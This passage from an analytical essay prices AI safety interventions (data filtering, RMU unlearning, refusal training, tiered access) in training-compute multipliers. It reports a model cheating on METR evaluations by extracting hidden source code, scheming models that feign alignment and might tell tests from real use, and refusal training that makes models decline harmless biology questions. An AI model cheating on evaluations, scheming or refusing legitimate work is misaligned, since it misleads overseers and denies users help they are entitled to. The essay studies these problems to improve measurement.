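Chen and colleagues filtered out real hazardous material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used a classifier to score every document for harmfulness and deleted those above a threshold. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's above-chance accuracy. At the threshold they chose, they found no significant drop in natural science, general knowledge, code, prose or mathematics.

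That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the price is 1.00. The margin of error on the hazard test was 0.4 percentage points for each model. Suppose a harmless four-option test had the same margin, read as one standard error, and the untreated model scored 70%. A fall of 1.1 points would be about two standard errors of the difference between the models. With the accuracy curve of Krajewski and colleagues and an invented exponent of 0.25, that fall gives a multiplier of about 1.2. A real loss worth nearly 20% of the training compute could therefore go undetected.

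Collateral loss is also easier to avoid when a filter removes less, and a filter that removed nothing would cause none. Chen and colleagues removed a third of the model's measured hazardous knowledge, whereas Rathi and Radford's filters brought medical exam scores close to chance. The collateral losses of two filters are comparable only if the filters have about the same effect on the forget set.

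O'Brien and colleagues trained larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens each. Their filter searches each document for 6,178 technical terms related to biological threats. The strong version deletes every document that contains at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage that used more specialised text. The weak version did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it passed those documents to a classifier, which kept about half of them.

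The table gives accuracy in percent. The hazard test consists of questions about biology related to weapons, and the model doesn't see the answer options. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage. The average covers MMLU, LAMBADA and two common-sense tests.

| | Hazard test | MMLU | LAMBADA | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 36.3 | 44.9 | 47.1 | 56.0 |
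| Strong filter | 24.4 | 43.2 | 47.3 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 26.8 | 44.8 | 54.1 | 57.9 |

Here too the general average moved in opposite directions, falling half a point with the strong filter and rising nearly two points with the weak one. Nearly all of the rise came from LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a story, which has no obvious connection with removing virology. The replacement text may have helped, or the models may have differed by chance, since there was only one per filter. If chance can move a LAMBADA score by seven points, changes of one or two points on other tests are weak evidence of the filter's effect.

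Most of the drop with the strong filter came from MMLU. If that score covers all 57 topics, it includes virology and biology, so part of the drop may be intended. A developer should measure the capability loss separately on the 53 unrelated topics and the two harmless biology topics, as O'Brien and colleagues do elsewhere in the paper.

Running the filter also takes compute. The version that used the most, with the classifier in both stages, took 0.83% as much compute as the training run, including building the classifier. That gives a multiplier of about 1.008 before counting any loss of capability.

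### Harmless text that the filter deletes

A filter that could find exactly the hazardous text would still do some collateral damage, because that text also teaches the model things worth knowing. Real filters add to the damage by deleting harmless text. A classifier's recall is the share of hazardous text it catches, and its precision is the share of the text it catches that is actually hazardous. If hazardous text makes up a share h of the training data, a filter with recall r and precision p deletes a share

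f = h·r/p

of which a fraction 1 − p is harmless. Suppose 1% of the text is hazardous and recall is 98%. With a precision of 44%, the filter deletes 2.2% of the data, and just over half of that is harmless. With a precision of 11%, it deletes 8.9%, nearly all of it harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues measured a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% for their list of terms. But more than a third of the documents in that test were hazardous, a far higher share than in ordinary web text, so the precision was probably lower in the real training data. The list alone deleted 8.4% of the main training set. Another of their filters deleted only documents that contained the listed terms and that the classifier rated more likely hazardous than not, and it removed 0.94%. If the classifier was right, about eight in nine of the documents that the list deleted were harmless. O'Brien and colleagues chose to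 delete too much rather than too little, and they regard better classifiers as an engineering problem that developers can solve.

The harmless documents that a filter deletes are concentrated in certain subjects. The list of terms includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "immunosuppressive therapies", so the strong filter would delete a page on vaccinating transplant patients but keep nearly every page on accounting. Deleting such pages reduces a model's coding ability only a little and its medical knowledge much more. Chen and colleagues likewise found that performance in natural science fell most when they filtered too aggressively.

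Developers can limit this damage through their choice of replacement for the deleted text. For their weak filter, O'Brien and colleagues filled the gap in the final stage with documents that contained the listed terms but that the classifier had cleared. This kept the share of scientific text about the same. Random web pages would have been more likely to help general knowledge than biology.

Better results on a classifier's own test don't guarantee a better filter. Chen and colleagues tested six methods on documents written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, scoring 0.96 out of 1 on a measure combining precision and recall. It was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they used it only to check what a smaller classifier had flagged. The model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the hazard test than the unfiltered model.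 Chen and colleagues suspect the filter failed because real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

A developer with a poor classifier can still remove most of the hazardous text by lowering the threshold for deletion. Rathi and Radford found that this works if the model is large enough to learn what it needs from the remaining text, but that heavier filtering made models worse at everything. Some of the capability lost to filtering may therefore be due to the poor classifier, and a developer could estimate how much by repeating the experiment with a better one.

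### Stand-in subjects and small models

Medicine and the biology covered on Wikipedia are much larger subjects than the making of biological weapons. Removing a smaller subject deletes less text, which should reduce the damage to adjacent knowledge. It also frees less compute, so the gains in general knowledge that Shilov and colleagues measured would shrink. But rare text is harder to find. If only 0.1% of the data is hazardous, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents will delete about ten harmless documents for every hazardous one. So the published multipliers for adjacent subjects could be too high or too low for a real hazard.

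The models are also small. Reflection AI's Beam was trained with more than 100 times as much compute as the 6.9-billion-parameter models, roughly 8,000 times as much as the largest model in the medical study and about 400,000 times as much as the Wikipedia model. Rathi and Radford found that filtering removed more medicine as their models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse because a much larger model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. A trend in the forget set also doesn't show how the damage to adjacent knowledge changes with scale, and the price depends on that.

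Shilov and colleagues measured only loss, because their models were too weak for tests of dangerous capabilities. Their results therefore don't show whether a model with higher loss on biology articles can still help with a dangerous task, or how many more patients would get a wrong answer from a model with higher loss on medical articles.

The results also depend on whether the model can look things up. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to each hazardous question, the models did well. A customer whose model can search the web may therefore lose less medical knowledge than a test without search suggests. Web search could also restore some of the hazardous knowledge, so the developer should test both medical and hazardous questions with the tools that customers will have.

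None of the four studies tested agentic work. Their retain sets consist of text loss, exam questions and short answers, so a price based on them leaves out the skills that bring in much of a developer's revenue. Deleting text about viruses may not harm a coding agent, but a company that sells one would have to measure that itself.

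## Losses that are hard to call intended or collateral

The company that deleted hazardous biology from its model decided in advance that the model should lose that subject and keep medicine. Other losses are harder to classify as intended or collateral. A vaccine developer and a terrorist trying to make a virus more contagious may need the same fact, so removing it would hinder both. A customer whose request the model refuses loses something even though the model still has the skill. Two developers can classify such losses differently in good faith and reach very different estimates of the collateral loss.

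### Knowledge with two uses

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public test of hazardous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), with 3,668 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Questions about how to build a weapon would be dangerous to publish, so Li, Pan and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels. They want models to keep general biology and to lose anything like a recipe for smallpox, but WMDP tests the level in between, which includes expert virology and methods for reconstructing viruses.

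Legitimate scientists also work at that middle level. *Token Buncher* (2025) objects that a significant part of WMDP is harmless specialist knowledge. Its example is a question about methods for screening synthetic DNA orders, a safeguard against people buying dangerous genes.

Li and colleagues also introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which makes a finished model lose a subject. It changes the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. When the model reads hazardous text, training pushes the activations in one layer towards a large, fixed, random target, so that later layers can't make sense of them. When it reads ordinary text, training keeps the activations close to those of the original model. Training minimises

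L = L_forget + α·L_retain

where L_forget is the average squared distance from the random target on hazardous text, L_retain is the average squared distance from the original activations on ordinary text, and α sets how strongly training protects everything else.

They applied RMU to biosecurity and cybersecurity but not to chemistry, because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the damage to general capabilities. The models are old, but the pattern is still instructive. The table gives percent accuracy before and after RMU, where guessing would score 25%.

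| | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| All of MMLU | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

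Yi-34B lost only 2 points overall on MMLU, but its virology score fell to the level of guessing and its computer security score fell by 38 points. If all 57 topics count equally, those two account for about 1.3 of the 2 points.

The accuracy curve of Krajewski and colleagues, with an invented exponent of 0.25, converts these losses into compute. The overall fall on MMLU is equivalent to dividing the untreated model's training compute by 1.4, and the fall in computer security to dividing it by about 800. The virology score is too low for the formula to give any figure. A developer who classes computer security as hacking skill would leave out the factor of 800, while one who classes it as skill at defending networks would have to include it.

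Li and colleagues count both subjects as collateral damage and write that RMU "unlearns too much". O'Brien and colleagues put virology in neither group when they filtered training data. Part of the damage came from the choice of ordinary text for RMU to protect. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology papers for this purpose, but RMU worked better with general encyclopedia articles, because text close to the hazardous material taught the model the unlearned knowledge again.

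Later work suggests that better training text would not fully solve the problem. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the damage to overlap inside the model. Hazardous and harmless tasks share vocabulary and reasoning, so changing the parameters that support one also weakens the other. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, measured this overlap in Qwen2.5-14B, a more recent open model. They mapped its activations for each question onto two dimensions and drew a boundary around 90% of WMDP's biosecurity questions. The boundary also enclosed 43% of MMLU's virology questions.

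An overall MMLU score can't show how much a method damages neighbouring subjects. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that lowers Zephyr-7B's WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5%, while the model's MMLU score falls only from 58.90% to 58.05%. With MMLU's 57 topics weighted equally, that 0.85-point fall could come entirely from a 48-point fall in computer security.

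### Skills that a model withholds

RMU does not fully remove knowledge. When Shilov and colleagues retrained their small Wikipedia models on biology, the RMU model took 50 training steps to match the untreated model, compared with 325 for the weak filter and 350 for gradient masking. The difference matters most if a developer publishes the model's parameters, because anyone can then retrain it.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain questions without trying to remove the underlying knowledge, and the model may then decline harmless questions too. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B to refuse hazardous biology questions, and its score on WMDP biosecurity fell from 79.2% to 1.9%. A model that had forgotten the subject would guess and score about 25%. The trained model also refused other questions, and its average accuracy on MMLU questions in biology, virology and non-scientific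 subjects fell from 79.7% to 47.9%.

Even ordinary models refuse some test questions. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of WMDP's biology questions and 1.7% of its chemistry questions. Those rates are too small to matter much, but a developer should still count refusals separately from wrong answers, because only wrong answers suggest missing knowledge.

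Lee and colleagues propose a way to make a model refuse more selectively. They first train the model further on biology papers, with a special marker in front of each hazardous sentence. They then fine-tune it to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and refuse them when it is absent. Customers never see the marker, so the model refuses their hazardous questions. The method depends on the developer keeping the parameters private.

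The next table shows the models' scores, in percent, on MMLU's virology questions when asked without answer options. Another AI model judged the answers, and each method was run only once.

| | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 34.3 | 0 | 65.7 |
| Marker method | 29.5 | 30.1 | 40.4 |
| Refusal training | 21.7 | 48.2 | 30.1 |
| RMU | 24.7 | 0 | 75.3 |

The marker method lowered accuracy by less than 5 points even though the model refused three questions in ten. If it had refused at random and otherwise answered as before, it would have answered only 24% of the questions correctly. It probably refused mostly questions that it would have got wrong anyway, so its refusal rate overstates how much useful help a virologist loses. Accuracy, however, counts a refusal and a wrong answer as equally bad. After a refusal, the virologist at least knows to look elsewhere, whereas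 RMU's wrong answers could mislead her.

To measure how well refusals stay on target, Lee and colleagues use

selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on harmless questions)/(refusal rate on hazardous questions)

A model that refuses only hazardous questions scores 1, and one that refuses hazardous and harmless questions equally often scores 0. On the open-ended questions, with virology as the harmless subject, the marker method scores 0.66 and refusal training 0.49. In a separate experiment, the share of correct answers in the marked training questions ranged from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge refused more selectively, with a moderate correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs. A developer may therefore have to choose between removing dangerous knowledge and preserving related harmless knowledge.

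More training compute may not fix a refusal, because the model may already be able to answer. A developer should therefore report how often the model refuses legitimate requests, rather than try to convert the refusals into a compute multiplier.

### One model with different prices

A developer can also withhold a skill from only some customers. Li and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which let some testers use versions of GPT-4 with fewer guardrails to study biological misuse. Suppose a developer does something similar with cybersecurity. Its public model refuses advanced requests, and only a small group of approved testers gets the full capabilities.

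No single multiplier describes such a restriction, even if it changes only advanced cybersecurity. A novelist who never asks about hacking loses nothing, so her multiplier is 1.00. An approved tester's multiplier is also 1.00, though getting approval may take weeks. A small security firm without approval can't get the advanced help, so it has no finite multiplier for that work. Averaging over these customers would be meaningless. The developer should instead state how many customers the restriction affects and how long approval takes.

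The firm's loss is also hard to classify. If the developer wants to stop attackers but can't tell the firm from an attacker, refusing the firm is a side effect that better identity checks could remove. Li and colleagues recommend such checks, so that the public gets an unlearned model and approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, get the original. They warn that unlearning alone may harm defenders as much as attackers.

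Shilov and colleagues suggest using gradient masking to produce both models from one training run. A developer could save a copy for approved researchers, then delete the parameters reserved for biology and release the resulting model to everyone else. The table gives the biology multipliers, converted from their compute penalties.

| | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 6.7 | 100 |
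| Looser settings | 1.43 | 8.3 |

With the original settings, even the researchers' copy is poor at biology, because biology articles could train only the small reserved part of the network. The looser settings reserve more of the network and let biology articles change some of the shared parameters too. This makes the researchers' copy much better, with multipliers of about 1.03 on related subjects and 0.99 on general knowledge, but the public copy keeps more biology. Shilov and colleagues call the public copy's 88% penalty only modestly below the 95% for data filtering, but as multipliers these are 8.3 and 20.

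The biology multiplier of 8.3 for the public copy is an intended loss, but the multiplier of 1.43 for the researchers' copy is collateral, because nobody wanted approved researchers to have a weaker model. A developer could avoid the collateral loss by training a second model normally, which would roughly double the total training compute.

### Scores won by cheating

An intervention can also lower a test score without removing any skill or withholding any legitimate help. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

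The horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. METR used other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. OpenAI supplied those benchmark results and had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

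Suppose a developer trained such a model to stop cheating and then compared its raw scores before and after. If every run that used to cheat now failed, the horizon would drop from 270 hours to 11.3 hours. The rough conversion from horizons to compute, which uses an exponent of 0.62, would turn that drop into a compute multiplier of about 167, although the model might be exactly as skilled as before.

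Counting cheating as failure doesn't solve the problem, because a model that stops cheating may honestly solve some of the tasks it would have cheated on. In an invented example, two models attempt the same 100 tasks. The untreated model solves 50 honestly, fails 30 and cheats on 20. The intervention changes only willingness to cheat, so the treated model gets the same results on the 80 tasks where the untreated model didn't cheat. It attempts the other 20 honestly and solves 8, so it scores 58 to the untreated model's 50 when cheating counts as failure.

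| Treatment of cheating runs | Untreated | Treated | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 70% | 58% | −12 points |
| Count as failures | 50% | 58% | +8 points |
| Discard | 62.5% | 58% | −4.5 points |
| Close the loopholes and rerun | 58% | 58% | 0 |

Discarding the runs fails because the untreated model cheated on harder tasks, which then count against only the treated model. To price the intervention fairly, a developer should rescore both models:

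1. Check the runs of both models for cheating, using the same method and without telling the checkers which model produced which run.
2. Close the loopholes that either model used, and rerun those tasks with both models under the same instructions. METR believes that the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat.
3. If a loophole can't be closed, drop that task for both models.
4. Calculate the multiplier from honest results, and report the rate of cheating separately.

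Dropping the 20 tasks for both models would also be a fair comparison, with each scoring 62.5%, but it would leave any damage on those tasks unmeasured. METR found that discarding Sol's cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

Rescoring depends on detecting the cheating. Training could teach a model to cheat less visibly, and its raw score would hardly fall, so a failed intervention would appear to leave capabilities intact. METR has a similar concern that future models with fewer overt faults may only have learned to evade detection.

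Finding a loophole also takes skill that a company testing software for security flaws would pay for. If the intervention only makes the model unwilling to cheat, the model should still find loopholes when someone authorises it to look. If it does worse at authorised searches than it did before the intervention, that loss would be collateral.

### Traits that could help a model scheme

A scheming model pretends to be aligned while it pursues other goals. Some proposals would make this harder by weakening traits that a schemer needs. A developer might delete training text about how companies test and monitor AI models, so that the model can't easily tell a test from real use. The developer might also train the model to care only about its current task, so that the model has less reason to behave well now to gain something later.

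Companies use AI models to write evaluations, look for flaws in them and audit other models, and a model that knew nothing about testing would be worse at all three. A company that removed knowledge of testing from its models to make its safety tests more trustworthy could therefore slow its own safety research.

Pursuing distant goals matters for any long project. An agent that cares only about the next hour has no reason to write clear notes for the next day's work, or to fix a design fault that will cause trouble only later. Schemers and good project managers both give up something now for a later benefit, but the schemer chose its own goal, whereas the manager's came from an employer. An intervention that removed only the schemer's kind of planning would leave long assigned tasks unharmed, but one that made the model short-sighted in general would harm them too.

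No published study appears to have removed either trait from a capable model and measured, in compute, the loss to legitimate work, so a price of 1.00 for such an intervention would be a guess. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment, but we can't tell from those observations how much legitimate work would suffer if the awareness were removed.

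A study could give the treated and untreated models the same two sets of tasks. In one, the models would find planted faults in an evaluation and decide from transcripts whether another agent had cheated. In the other, they would do short and long projects that need the same individual skills. If the treated model matched the untreated one on the short projects but did worse on the long ones, the intervention probably damaged planning. Before comparing scores, the developer would have to correct them for cheating, because a model that knows less about tests may find it harder to exploit them.

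### Whether an adopter should count intended losses

One view is that the price of an intervention should never include an intended loss, because that loss is the benefit the developer wants, and counting it would hold the benefit against the intervention. The opposing view is that a company loses sales when its model can't answer virologists' questions, and society loses research, whatever the developer intended. Anyone predicting whether companies will adopt an intervention can't ignore either loss.

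Both views are partly right. When a hazard score drops, fewer people can misuse the model, which is the intended benefit, but fewer people can also use the same knowledge legitimately, which helps nobody. Including the lost legitimate use therefore doesn't count the same effect twice. But it is a mistake to measure that loss by the compute needed to restore the knowledge, since nobody plans to restore it.

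For the company that deleted hazardous biology, the multipliers for coding, general knowledge and medicine have a geometric mean of 1.20. If training costs $50 million, making up those losses would cost about $10 million. Suppose vaccine developers and other legitimate users would have paid the company $4 million for the deleted knowledge over the model's life. The company should then count $14 million, which is $10 million in compute plus $4 million in lost sales, rather than add the $2.45 billion implied by the multiplier of 50 for hazardous biology. If it gives those users a separate, unrestricted model, it should replace most of the $4 million with the cost of checking their identities and running that model.

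The $4 million leaves out research that never happens, which a regulator would want to include.

A developer comparing the damage done by two techniques that remove the same knowledge can leave out lost sales, which are about the same for both. It needs to count them when deciding whether to remove the knowledge at all.

### Fixing the forget set in advance

Because so much depends on which losses count as intended, a developer should fix the forget set before seeing any results and report the target, the adjacent subjects and everything else separately. The weak and strict filters that Shilov and colleagues tested on Wikipedia show what can go wrong otherwise. The figures below are equally weighted geometric means over the kept subjects.

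| | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Target: biology | 20 | 25 |
| Adjacent: medicine, chemistry, environment | 1.08 | 3.03 |
| Remaining: general knowledge | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Price with only biology in the forget set | 0.99 | 1.62 |
| Price after moving adjacent subjects into the forget set | 0.91 | 0.87 |

With only biology in the forget set, the strict filter requires 62% more compute. If a developer decides after seeing the results that the filter was always meant to remove medicine, chemistry and the environment as well, the estimate for the same model drops to 0.87 times the baseline compute. The strict filter then seems to save compute, and it even looks better than the weak one.

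A developer could make that argument sincerely, because the strict filter deliberately deleted articles on those subjects. But Shilov and colleagues wanted to remove biology, and deleting the other articles was only a means of doing so. The forget set should therefore be defined by the harm the developer wants to prevent, regardless of what text the filter deletes.

RMU's results would also have looked better if Li and colleagues had counted virology and computer security as intended losses. Yi-34B's average MMLU score would then have fallen by about 0.7 points, over the other 55 topics, instead of 2. They reported both subjects separately, so readers can see the damage.

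Three separate lines also work for interventions that change behaviour, if the developer tests both the behaviour it wants to stop and a legitimate use of the same skill.

| Intervention | Target | Adjacent | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning hazardous biology | WMDP biosecurity | Virology, medicine | Coding, history |
| Restricting cyber functions | Help given to attackers | Help given to defenders | Ordinary programming |
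| Training against cheating | Rate of cheating | Authorised searches for loopholes | Honest success on tasks |
| Training against scheming | Recognising tests, pursuing its own distant goals | Writing evaluations, long assigned projects | Short tasks |

Fixing the forget set in advance does not stop a developer from choosing one that is too broad. A developer could declare all of virology hazardous before training and never have to report the loss to vaccine research as collateral. It should have to explain, preferably to outside experts, how each subject in the set could contribute to the harm. It could also hide damage by filling the adjacent group with subjects that the intervention was unlikely to affect. To prevent this, it should publish the result for each subject as well as the average.

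Choosing a technique's settings after seeing the results causes a subtler bias. Lee and colleagues tried several settings for each method and kept the one with the best combined score on WMDP and MMLU virology, the same tests they used to compare the methods. Even with a fixed forget set, the chosen settings may have scored well partly by luck. A developer can avoid this by choosing settings on one set of questions and reporting results on another.

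Sometimes a developer has a good reason to change the forget set later, for example because biologists discover that a seemingly harmless technique makes a virus easier to spread. It should then publish the collateral loss under both the old and new sets, so readers can see how much of the change in reported loss comes from changing the set.
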